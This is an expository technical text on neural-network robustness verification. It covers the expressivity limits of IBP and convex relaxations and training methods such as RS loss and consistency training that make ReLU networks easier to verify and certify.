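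The proof of NP-hardness encodes a logical formula as a network. The network's largest output is above ½ + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most ½ − δ if none does. Even a rough estimate of the maximum, accurate to within δ, is therefore enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. If a fast method could turn any network into one with nearly exact IBP bounds, running IBP on the result would give such an estimate. No such method exists unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, but training might still find provable networks for particular tasks.

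### Three points that IBP cannot fully certify

For some functions, IBP's bounds can be nearly exact but not exact. Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, where a network with one output should be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. For any ε below 1, the regions of radius ε around the points don't overlap. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable if IBP proves the right sign on all three regions for every ε below 1, and they prove that no ReLU network is completely provable on these points, whatever its width, depth or layout.

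The function 1 − |x| has the right sign on all of these regions. A ReLU network can compute it as

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

For x between −ε and ε, the true output range is 1 − ε to 1. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to ε, so IBP gives 1 − 2ε to 1 and proves that the output is positive only when ε is below ½.

The two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Their sum is 1 in both cases, so the network's output is 0. The midpoint (½, ½) has the same sum, but no input produces it. IBP includes this midpoint once ε reaches ½, before x can reach −1 or 1.

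Mirman and colleagues show that something similar happens in every ReLU network with one input. If the network has the same output y at two inputs, IBP's range already includes y on some interval strictly between them. They prove this one operation at a time, and the error enters at additions, through midpoints like the one above. The impossibility result then takes four steps:

1. Suppose IBP proves the right sign on every region. IBP is sound, so the network's output is negative between −3 and −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative between 1 and 3.
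2. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output is 0 at −1 and at 1.
3. IBP's range therefore includes 0 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1.
4. This interval fits inside a region around 0 with a radius below 1. Enlarging a region never shrinks IBP's range, so the range on that region also includes 0, and IBP doesn't prove the sign there. This contradicts the assumption.

*The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), the published version of this work, states that no network can compute a non-invertible function with IBP bounds that are precise everywhere. This limit applies to functions that leave a value and return to it, as 1 − |x| does. The falling ramp is also non-invertible, because it is flat on both sides, but it never returns to a value it has left, and the nested network bounds it exactly.

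### How much the three-point theorem demands

The theorem requires one network to work for every ε below 1. As ε approaches 1, neighbouring regions with opposite labels almost touch, and the output of any correct network comes arbitrarily close to zero on them. For a fixed ε, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify.

A network built from two steep ramps shows how this works. Each ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width w, with the first centred at −1 and the second at 1. The network outputs the first ramp minus the second minus ½, which has the right sign on every region. Nested ReLUs give each ramp exact IBP bounds, so the only error comes from the subtraction. IBP then certifies all three points for every ε below 1 − w/4.

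| Network | IBP certifies all three points for ε below | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ramps, w = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ramps, w = 0.1 | 0.975 | 10 |
| Ramps, w = 0.01 | 0.9975 | 100 |

We can make the uncertified part arbitrarily small but never zero, and shrinking it requires steeper slopes. The theorem shows only that an error exists, not how large it must be or whether it grows with depth or dimension.

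Mirman and colleagues' result can't by itself explain why the certified accuracy of trained networks is so much lower than their ordinary accuracy, although they present it as an explanation. Benchmarks fix a value of ε, and if there is any space between the regions of different classes, IBP can certify some network on all of them. Low certified accuracy on such a benchmark must then have other causes, such as the network's size or how it was trained.

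### Why one hidden layer is worse

A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer, even when there is space between the regions. Mirman and colleagues place k points on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, and fix a radius α of at most 1. They prove that IBP can't certify any network with one hidden layer, however wide, on all the regions of radius α once k reaches 2/α, rounded up, plus 5. That is 9 points for α = 0.5, 25 for α = 0.1 and 205 for α = 0.01.

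The output of such a network is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so its slope at any point is the sum of the active neurons' signed slopes. To alternate between −1 and 1, the output has to turn around at every point, and each turn requires some neurons to switch on or off. A neuron that switches on as x moves in one direction stays on as x continues in that direction. The slopes of the active neurons largely cancel in the output, but IBP adds their absolute values. Towards one end of the row, this total eventually exceeds 2/α, so the IBP range on a region of radius α is too wide to have a single sign.

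In this case the error grows with the number of times the label alternates. Mirman and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any set of labelled points on a line, for every ε up to half the smallest distance between two points. All the points can therefore have robust regions at the same time, and only the IBP proof of their robustness fails.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. We can put a ramp halfway between each pair of neighbouring points and alternately add and subtract the ramps. If they are no wider than the 2 − 2α gap between regions, every ramp is constant on every region and IBP is exact there. This takes k − 1 neurons in each hidden layer. In this example, extra depth tightens the bounds, whereas in random networks the bounds loosen exponentially with depth.

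Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to bounded activation functions that never decrease, but not to non-monotone ones such as the absolute value. If a neuron computes |x| directly, IBP bounds 1 − |x| exactly. But in preliminary experiments, they found that non-monotone activation functions didn't make networks easier to train or certify.

### Which functions tighter relaxations can bound exactly

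*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question for tighter relaxations. It considers continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks compute. A relaxation can exactly express such a function if some network computes it and the relaxation gives that network's true minimum and maximum on every input box.

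For functions of one input, the results are as follows.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| Linear relaxation, lower line always 0 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Linear relaxation, lower line always z | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons of a layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

IBP succeeds on monotone functions because they are sums of ramps that all rise or all fall. Every ramp then reaches its minimum at the same end of the input interval, so bounding each one separately loses no precision.

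The simplest convex function on which IBP fails is |x|. For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds the equivalent network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) between 0 and 2. A linear relaxation with 0 as the lower line for each ReLU gives the exact range, 0 to 1, because the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1 everywhere.

The choice of network still matters. The formula −x + 2 · max(0, x) also computes |x|, but the same relaxation gives it a lower bound of −1. The triangle relaxation is exact for both formulas because it uses both lower lines. For this formula those lines become −x and x, and at every x at least one of them is nonnegative.

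This advantage grows with the number of bends in a convex function. A network with one hidden layer can build such a function from one neuron per bend plus a linear term, and each neuron can be active to the left or right of its bend. With ten bends there are 1,024 such networks, and Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle is exact for all of them. With the lower line fixed at 0, only one network of a similar form has exact bounds. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could have more good networks to choose from, if the optimisation works.

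### The larger of two numbers

Even for a function of two inputs as simple as max(x₁, x₂), Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network can compute it with exact triangle bounds on every box. The function is convex and never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at a box's lowest and highest corners gives its exact range.

One ReLU is enough to compute the function:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

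If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the ReLU's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1. The upper line then gives a bound of

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1. The triangle has forgotten that x₁ − x₂ can't be positive when x₂ is 1.

A larger network can't avoid this. It has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a small box in which every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that, within this box, replacing the network with the formula above never loosens the triangle bounds. The formula's bounds are inexact there, so the original network's bounds are too.

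This argument also shows that if the box has side s, the true range has width s and the computed range has width at least 1.5s. Every network that computes the maximum therefore has boxes on which the tightness τ is at most ⅔. The absolute error on those boxes may be tiny, since s may be tiny.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, so the theorem covers IBP and all the linear relaxations. It also applies to any larger number of inputs, because a function can ignore the extra ones. But it doesn't show that the error grows with the number of inputs or with depth.

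### Relaxing many neurons together

Relaxing the ReLU jointly with x₂ makes the upper bound on the maximum exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a relaxation that encloses the ReLU's output and all the inputs of its layer in the smallest convex set. For inputs between 0 and 1, this gives the constraint max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to 1. Some multi-neuron methods relax only unstable neurons jointly. This network has just one, so those methods reduce to the triangle relaxation and return 1.5.

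Mao and colleagues then study the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, however many neurons the layer has. They prove that it can still be arbitrarily loose. The error comes from convexity itself, as a network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows. Its first layer computes

p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, 1 − x).

As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (p, q) moves from (0, 2) down to (0, 1) and then diagonally to (1, 0). The smallest convex set containing this path is the triangle with those points as corners. The triangle also includes (½, 1), which no input produces.

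Let the later layers approximate K · p(p + q − 1) to within ½, for some large K. This expression is 0 everywhere on the path, so the network's true outputs stay between −½ and ½, but at (½, 1) it equals K/4. Sound bounds on the later layers must cover every point in the set they receive, including (½, 1), and constraints on those layers can't remove a point from that set. The computed range is therefore at least K/4 − 1 wide, while the true range is at most 1 wide. With K = 4,000, the computed range is at least 999 times as wide as the true range.

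This error is relative to the true range, so it is a real loss of tightness. The theorem shows that a network exists for any given ratio, but it doesn't establish how the ratio depends on depth or width. The example needs only one input, so high input dimension isn't the cause.

A relaxation that treats the whole network as one block is exact, because it directly encloses the true inputs and outputs in a convex set. Mao and colleagues show that if a block covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, even 90%, the relative error can be arbitrarily large.

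The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the two parts of the network. If the two parts have 10 layers in total, adding 100 identity layers makes 110, so a block may cover 99. That is too few to reach from one part to the other, so the relaxation again fills in the bend between them. Depth matters in this proof only because it separates the two parts. A verifier could delete identity layers before it starts, and the theorem doesn't show that trained deep networks contain anything equivalent.

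### Rewriting the network or splitting the region

Mao and colleagues also prove a positive result. For any ReLU network and any convex input region with flat sides, there is another network that computes the same outputs on the region and has exact bounds under the tightest layerwise relaxation. If the true output range is m to n, the new network passes the old output y through

m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n).

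The clip leaves every true output unchanged. Relaxing the two ReLUs together lets the verifier bound their difference between 0 and n − m. But building the clip requires m and n, which are the bounds the verifier is meant to compute.

Mao and colleagues contrast this result with the impossibility theorem for single-neuron relaxations, but the two make different demands. The clip has to work on only one region, while the theorem about the maximum requires a single network to be exact on every box. On one region, even IBP can be exact. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, it bounds

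1 − max(0, 1 − max(x₁, x₂))

between 0 and 1, even when it computes the inner maximum with the one-ReLU formula and bounds it by 2. On a smaller box, the same network has loose bounds again.

The one-ReLU formula for the maximum gives a fairer comparison. Its output is a linear function of x₂ and the ReLU, and replacing a set with the smallest convex set that contains it doesn't change the maximum or minimum of a linear function. The multi-neuron relaxation is therefore exact for this network on every box, while no single-neuron relaxation can achieve this for any network that computes the maximum.

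The difference also affects how many cases a complete verifier must check. To find the largest of d numbers, a network can compare the first two, then compare the larger with the third, and so on. Mao and colleagues show that splitting neurons with a single-neuron relaxation can take 2^(d−1) cases to guarantee exact bounds. For 20 inputs between 0 and 1, that is 524,288 cases, while the multi-neuron relaxation needs only one. Their count assumes that the verifier splits neurons until all are stable, but proving a property often doesn't require this.

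## Training for fewer unstable neurons

Training a network so that few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation region reduces the number of cases a complete verifier has to check. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding steps to adversarial training.

### A penalty on the product of the bounds

The product of the signs of a neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u is 1 if the neuron is stable and −1 if it is unstable. Training can't use this product directly, because it adjusts weights according to how a small change affects the loss, and a small change in l or u almost never flips a sign. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty, which they call RS loss (for ReLU stability):

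−tanh(1 + l · u).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The penalty is therefore close to 1 when l · u is far below zero and close to −1 when it is far above. Training adds up the penalties of all neurons, multiplies the sum by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

Writing the bounds as l = c − r and u = c + r, with centre c and radius r, shows how the penalty moves them:

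l · u = c² − r².

Training can raise this product by moving the centre away from zero or by narrowing the interval. For bounds of −1 and 3, the centre is 1 and the radius is 2, so the penalty pushes the centre up and the radius down until both bounds are positive. For bounds of −3 and 1, it pushes both bounds below zero. If the centre is exactly zero, the penalty does not move it and can only narrow the interval.

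The product lu also appears in the relaxation error. The offset of the upper line is −lu/(u − l), or (r² − c²)/(2r) for an interval with centre c and half-width r. This offset falls when the centre moves away from zero or the interval narrows, so RS loss can tighten linear bounds even at neurons that remain unstable.

| Bounds | l · u | Penalty | Fall in penalty per unit rise in l · u |
|---|---|---|---|
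| −4 to 4 | −16 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| −1 to 3 | −3 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 to 3.9 | −0.39 | −0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 | −0.99 | 0.03 |

The last column shows that the push is strongest for moderately narrow intervals and vanishes for wide ones, where tanh is flat. The penalty also depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing a neuron's weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it turns bounds of −1 and 3 into −0.1 and 0.3. The penalty then falls from 0.96 to −0.75, although the neuron is as unstable as before. Experiments therefore have to count the stable neurons directly, because the penalty can fall without any more neurons becoming stable.

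Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds l and u during training with interval arithmetic, since solving linear programs at every step would take too long. Interval arithmetic overcounts unstable neurons, so the penalty covers every neuron that can switch and some that cannot.

### How much sparsity contributes

Adversarial training alone left a digit classifier hard to verify. Xiao and colleagues used a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which represents the on/off state of each unstable neuron as a variable that must be 0 or 1. With a limit of one hour per image, it proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for 19 of the first 100 test images. Four others were misclassified or had a counterexample, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining 77.

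The researchers then made the weights sparse, with many equal to zero, by adding ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and afterwards setting every weight with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. Certified accuracy rose to 89.13% on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of only 120 seconds. Test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

Xiao and colleagues credit this to sparsity, but the ℓ1 penalty also reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 1,518 to 505. The penalty shrinks the sum of a first-layer neuron's absolute weights, and the radius of that neuron's interval is ε times this sum. Certified accuracy was 82.17% after training with the penalty. Setting the small weights to zero then raised it to 89.13% while barely changing the number of unstable neurons, so this second gain is clearer evidence for sparsity itself.

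Xiao and colleagues also replaced ReLUs that rarely changed state on the training images. They set a neuron's output to zero if the neuron was active on fewer than 10% of the images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it was inactive on fewer than 10%. This brought certified accuracy to 91.58%, and they used the resulting network as the control for testing RS loss.

### What RS loss adds

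In one comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained six networks to classify digits, varying only the weight on RS loss. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.0005 left 16% as many unstable neurons, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered test accuracy by 1.00 percentage point.

The main results use smaller weights for the digit networks, so that test accuracy fell by less than half a point. Each cell below gives the control first and the network with RS loss second.

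| Dataset and ε | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
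| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

The speed-up is 4 to 13 times on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, certified accuracy nearly triples, but accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls by ten points.

The network trained with RS loss may also have become less robust. The control classified 31.28% of images correctly under attack, so its share of robust images is between 7.09% and 31.28%. For the network with RS loss, the verifier found enough counterexamples to put this share between 20.27% and 22.74%. The verifier ran out of time on 2.5% of the test set, down from about 26% for the control. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore seems to come from proofs that now finish in time.

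### Later ways to stabilise neurons

RS loss depends on computed bounds, which change with ε and become loose in deep networks. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing bounds during training. For each training image x, the method searches the perturbation region for an input x′ that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave at x. Like an adversarial attack, the search takes ten small steps along the gradient. The training loss is lower when the neurons behave more similarly at x and x′.

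For each hidden layer, Liu and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between the pre-activation vectors at x and x′, because comparing signs directly would again give training no useful gradient. They give larger layers less weight, since strict constraints on them could limit what the network can learn. A further term keeps the output probabilities at x and x′ similar.

The cosine is a rough substitute for counting switches. If two neurons have pre-activations (10, 0.1) at x and (10, −0.1) at x′, the second neuron has switched, but the cosine is 0.9998. The search can also miss inputs at which other neurons switch. Consistency training can therefore fail to penalise unstable neurons, whereas RS loss penalises some stable ones.

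Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They fine-tuned the same ordinarily trained network with each method, keeping the test accuracies close, and then ran α,β-CROWN on 200 images with a limit of 180 seconds per image.

| Network | Training method | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Images proved robust, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.17 million parameters | Adversarial | 69.6% | 50.8% | 79 |
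| | RS loss | 69.3% | 60.9% | 89 |
| | Consistency | 69.0% | 77.6% | 92 |
| Medium, 0.34 million | Adversarial | 74.4% | 39.4% | 57 |
| | RS loss | 74.4% | 49.4% | 83 |
| | Consistency | 74.0% | 56.8% | 91 |
| Large, 2.5 million | Adversarial | 77.8% | 17.0% | 2 |
| | RS loss | 78.0% | 21.9% | 5 |
| | Consistency | 77.0% | 80.1% | 51 |

On the large network, consistency training yields ten times as many proofs as RS loss. On the small one it yields only three more, although the share of stable neurons is 17 points higher. When Liu and colleagues required higher accuracy on the small network, both methods reached 75.0%, with 66 proofs for consistency training and 3 for RS loss. But under attack, the network trained for consistency still got 56.1% of answers right, compared with only 26.4% for the one trained with RS loss, so much of the gap in proofs reflects robustness rather than ease of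 verification.

Other methods act on individual neurons. In 2024, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, in *Training for Verification*, combined three ways of stabilising neurons with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested all 18 combinations with three modern verifiers. One of the three is RS loss. The other two work as follows:

- Bias shaping looks for unstable neurons with a bound close to zero and shifts their biases. A neuron with bounds −0.2 and 2.2 needs a shift of only 0.2 to become always active. The shift leaves its weights alone, so the interval keeps its width.
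- Stable pruning ranks neurons by the same distance but removes them, a few at a time. Training continues after each round so that the remaining neurons can compensate.

Methods for estimating instability range from running the training images through the network, which takes little compute but can miss unstable neurons, to linear relaxations with optimised slopes. Xu and colleagues report solving up to five times as many problems and verifying up to 14 times faster, with no loss in test accuracy or increase in training time. These are the largest gains across the 18 combinations.

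Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives selected neurons a linear activation function. Such a neuron has no bend, so it adds no relaxation error and never needs splitting. Liu and colleagues say the method replaces unstable neurons, but Xu and colleagues describe the replaced neurons as likely to be always active. The difference matters because an always-active neuron already behaves linearly, whereas replacing one that switches reduces the network's ability to compute nonlinear functions. Xu and colleagues add that existing verifiers need changes to benefit from these linear neurons.

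When a method alters a trained network, the proof applies only to the altered version. Duong and colleagues raise this point in favour of VeriStable, which leaves the network unchanged.

### Separating stability from its side effects

These experiments show that training for stability often makes verification faster. They don't yet show that having fewer unstable neurons is the reason, since the same training can make weights smaller or sparser, or leave the network computing a simpler function. In the extreme case, every hidden neuron is always inactive, so the network has no unstable neurons and is trivial to verify, but it gives every image the same answer and classifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ten-point drop in test accuracy at 8/255 suggests that RS loss moved the network some way toward this extreme.

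Varying only the coefficient of RS loss rules out differences in architecture and in the rest of the training method, but the network's other properties can still change because the penalty acts on all the weights. Xiao and colleagues also report the time the verifier needs to set up each problem. They say this time depends mainly on how the verifier computes the bounds and on the number of variables, and hence on sparsity. On digits at ε = 0.1, RS loss reduced it from 9.61 to 4.98 seconds. Stable neurons also simplify the set-up, so the reduction is consistent with the weights also becoming sparser but doesn't prove it.

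In two of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the number of unstable neurons and the solving time moved in opposite directions. When they computed RS loss with naive intervals, which are looser, the networks for larger regions had more unstable neurons than the control.

| Digits | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, control | 198 | 9.41 s | 86.45% |
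| ε = 0.2, RS loss with naive intervals | 217 | 8.50 s | 85.54% |
| ε = 0.3, control | 161 | 11.80 s | 77.99% |
| ε = 0.3, RS loss with naive intervals | 179 | 6.43 s | 76.70% |

At ε = 0.3, the solving time almost halved even though the number of unstable neurons rose by 11%. Some of the speedup may be due to counterexamples, which a verifier can often find quickly. According to the verifier's results, at most 79.12% of images could be robust in the regularised network, compared with 83.83% in the control. Smaller errors at the neurons that stayed unstable could also explain the speedup.

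Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with the weight β on their consistency term, using 50 images and the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255.

| β | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Images proved robust, of 50 | Average time, proofs and timeouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 180 s |
| 1 | 72.2% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 11 | 96.1 s |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.2% | 60.9% | 17 | 71.0 s |
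| 6 | 67.1% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 16 | 42.9 s |
| 9 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 16 | 34.4 s |

Comparing β = 0 with β = 1 reveals little about the effect of stability, because the network trained without the consistency term isn't robust and there is almost nothing to prove. The comparison between β = 3 and β = 9 is fairer because accuracy under attack barely changes. The share of stable neurons rises by 13 percentage points and the average time halves, but the number of proofs doesn't increase. With 16 proofs and an average time of 34.4 seconds, at most three images can have reached the 180-second timeout. Nearly all the other images must therefore have been misclassified or had a counterexample, and more stability could not have produced proofs for them.

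The share of stable neurons can also stay almost constant while verification results change greatly. Liu and colleagues found this when they trained their largest digit network with several combinations of methods and tried to verify it at ε = 0.3.

| Training method | Stable neurons | Accuracy under attack | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 52.5% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial and consistency | 57.4% | 92.3% | 4.4% |
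| RS loss and consistency | 53.8% | 91.2% | 38.9% |

All three networks have the same architecture, so similar shares mean similar numbers of unstable neurons. A difference of about one percentage point in stability can hardly explain why the proof rate rises from zero to 38.9%. A plausible explanation is that RS loss acts on computed bounds and so shrinks the relaxation errors of neurons that remain unstable, while the consistency term compares only individual inputs. Liu and colleagues don't report the sizes of these errors, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

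The number of unstable neurons also depends on the size of the network. This network has about 48,000 ReLUs, so roughly 23,000 are unstable even though 52.5% are stable. The smallest digit network has a slightly lower stable share after consistency training, 47.8%, but with 4,804 ReLUs it has only about 2,500 unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 60.1% of the images.

Together, the results support the claim that stabilizing neurons makes a complete verifier finish faster. Experiments that tighten hidden bounds on a fixed network also support it, since smaller weights or lost capacity can't explain the reduction in subproblems there. But the number of unstable neurons doesn't explain the whole effect.

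### Faster complete verification and tighter incomplete bounds

If every neuron is stable on the region, a complete verifier has one case to check and back-substitution is exact, but IBP can still be very loose.

Stable neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for tight IBP bounds. Suppose we put a ReLU after each hidden layer of the eight-layer rotation network, add 100 to every value before the ReLU and subtract it again in the next layer. For small input regions around zero, all the neurons are always active and the network still returns its input unchanged. RS loss is practically at its minimum, but the IBP box is still 16 times too wide. In the stack of blocks that compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), all the neurons are unstable on a region around zero, yet IBP is exact at any depth.

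Xiao and colleagues suggest that their method should also help incomplete verifiers based on relaxations, since unstable neurons are the main source of error in those verifiers. This conclusion follows for back-substitution, but all their verification results come from a complete verifier.

The evidence from certified training is less favourable. Shi and colleagues write that RS loss "was shown not to improve certified training", citing a 2021 paper by Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. That paper makes a different claim, that adversarial training with RS loss is less effective than other certified defences. This doesn't establish that RS loss fails to improve certified training, because it could still help when added to a certified training method.

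Xiao and colleagues' own comparison supports the second claim. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified training method they list reached 35.20% certified accuracy and 54.20% test accuracy, against 20.27% and 40.45% for RS loss. The figures for the certified training method come from 500 images and a region about 4% smaller, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. On digits at ε = 0.1, the certified accuracies were closer, at 96.60% and 94.33%.

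Adding RS loss to IBP training would probably bring little benefit. The penalty doesn't target lost dependence, and IBP training already leaves very few unstable neurons for it to remove, partly because it makes many neurons permanently inactive.

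## Training on the bounds themselves

Certified training with IBP puts the computed bounds into the loss. For each training image, IBP gives an upper bound on the logit difference of every wrong class. The cross-entropy loss normally takes the differences themselves and grows when a wrong class scores close to the right one or above it. Here it takes the upper bounds instead. With one wrong class and an upper bound B, the loss is ln(1 + e^B), which falls as B moves further below zero. Lyu and colleagues write the full training loss as

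κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · loss on the IBP bounds,

where κ sets the balance between accuracy on unperturbed images and provable robustness.

### How the loss penalises cancellation

The two losses can differ in how they rank networks that compute the same function. Take a linear network with one input x, between 0.5 and 1.5, and two paths to the logit difference d. If the paths have weights −3 and 2, then d = −x, and its true maximum is −0.5. IBP adds the absolute values of the weights, so the radius is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Since d is −1 at the midpoint of the input range, the upper bound is −1 + 2.5 = 1.5. Reducing both absolute values by the same amount leaves d unchanged but lowers the bound.

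| Path weights | τ | IBP upper bound | Ordinary loss at x = 1 | Loss on the IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.70 |
| −2 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| −1 and 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The ordinary loss is the same in every row, so minimizing it does nothing to remove paths that cancel. As these paths disappear, the loss on the IBP bound falls and τ rises.

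Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. They look at the extra loss that the perturbation causes, which is the IBP loss at ε minus the loss at ε = 0. To a first approximation, a small gradient step that reduces this extra loss never reduces τ, under these conditions:

- Every input lies between −1 and 1.
- τ has the same value for every pair of input and output, and varies smoothly with the weights.
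- A small change in the weights affects the true radius much less, in relative terms, than it affects the IBP radius. The ratio between the two effects is at most c, where 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c and M is the largest true output radius for inputs of radius 1.

The last condition matters most. It requires that the weights can change the amount of cancellation while leaving the function almost unchanged, as in the example. For M = 1, c can be as large as 0.28, but for M = 10 it can be only 0.046. A linear network without biases can't produce a logit larger than M, so a confident classifier needs a large M and therefore a very small c. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss, which may push τ the other way, so experiments are needed to determine whether τ rises in real networks.

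### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on one four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. An asterisk marks an accuracy they took from earlier publications. They give no certified accuracy for adversarial (PGD) training.

| Method | ε | τ | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4%* | 60.7%* |
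| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2%* | 62.0%* |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7%* | 26.7%* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4%* | 27.9%* |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At ε = 2/255, the IBP box is about 1,000 times too wide after adversarial training and only 1.25 times too wide after IBP training. At both values of ε, test accuracy falls with each increase in τ.

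The methods rank differently by certified accuracy than by tightness. At 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy is 6.4 points higher than IBP's, although its tightness is less than a quarter of IBP's. COLT and IBP-R certify even more, but their published results may rest on different verifiers and time limits. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues found the same change with ε in a second experiment, where they trained a three-layer network at many values of ε between 0.00001 and 0.05. With IBP and SABR, τ rose with ε until it reached 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed τ. The tighter networks had lower certified and test accuracy for ε up to 0.005, but higher certified accuracy from 0.01 upwards.

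These values of τ come from the local approximation for very small regions. When checked against exact computation on CIFAR-10, the approximation overstated τ by about 1.2% for an IBP-trained network, which is far too little to affect the comparison.

### Restricted signs and dead neurons

The sign condition for exact IBP bounds explains part of the lost accuracy. In a dense network, the condition allows only a small share of the signs in the combined weight matrix to be chosen freely. A network with τ near 1 nearly meets this condition, so it can't compute many of the functions it otherwise could.

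IBP training also makes neurons permanently inactive. A neuron with pre-activation bounds of −1 and 3 has an interval from 0 to 3 after the ReLU. Raising the bias by 1 makes the neuron always active, but the interval then runs from 0 to 4. Lowering the bias by 3 instead makes it always inactive and shrinks the interval to a single point, so the neuron adds nothing to the radius of any later layer. Shi and colleagues attribute IBP training's bias towards inactive neurons to this advantage. A neuron that is inactive for every training image is called dead, and it is hard to revive because its gradient is zero. Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons die during training with either IBP or CROWN-IBP, and Shi and colleagues found that shorter warm-ups make the problem worse.

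Shi and colleagues' remedy is batch normalisation. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean pre-activation over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean moves the neuron's intervals towards zero, so the neuron tends to be active for some images and inactive for others. The learned shift can partly undo this centring. A penalty for unstable neurons, by contrast, pushes the intervals away from zero. Earlier certified training used batch normalisation in some layers or in none, whereas Shi and colleagues put it after every linear layer and compute the mean and standard deviation from unperturbed images.

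They combined it with IBP initialisation and with warm-up penalties that keep the interval widths steady and the active and inactive states balanced. This gave a certified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the data. Training took 20 to 60 times less computation than the previous best methods, but this reduction comes from all the changes combined.

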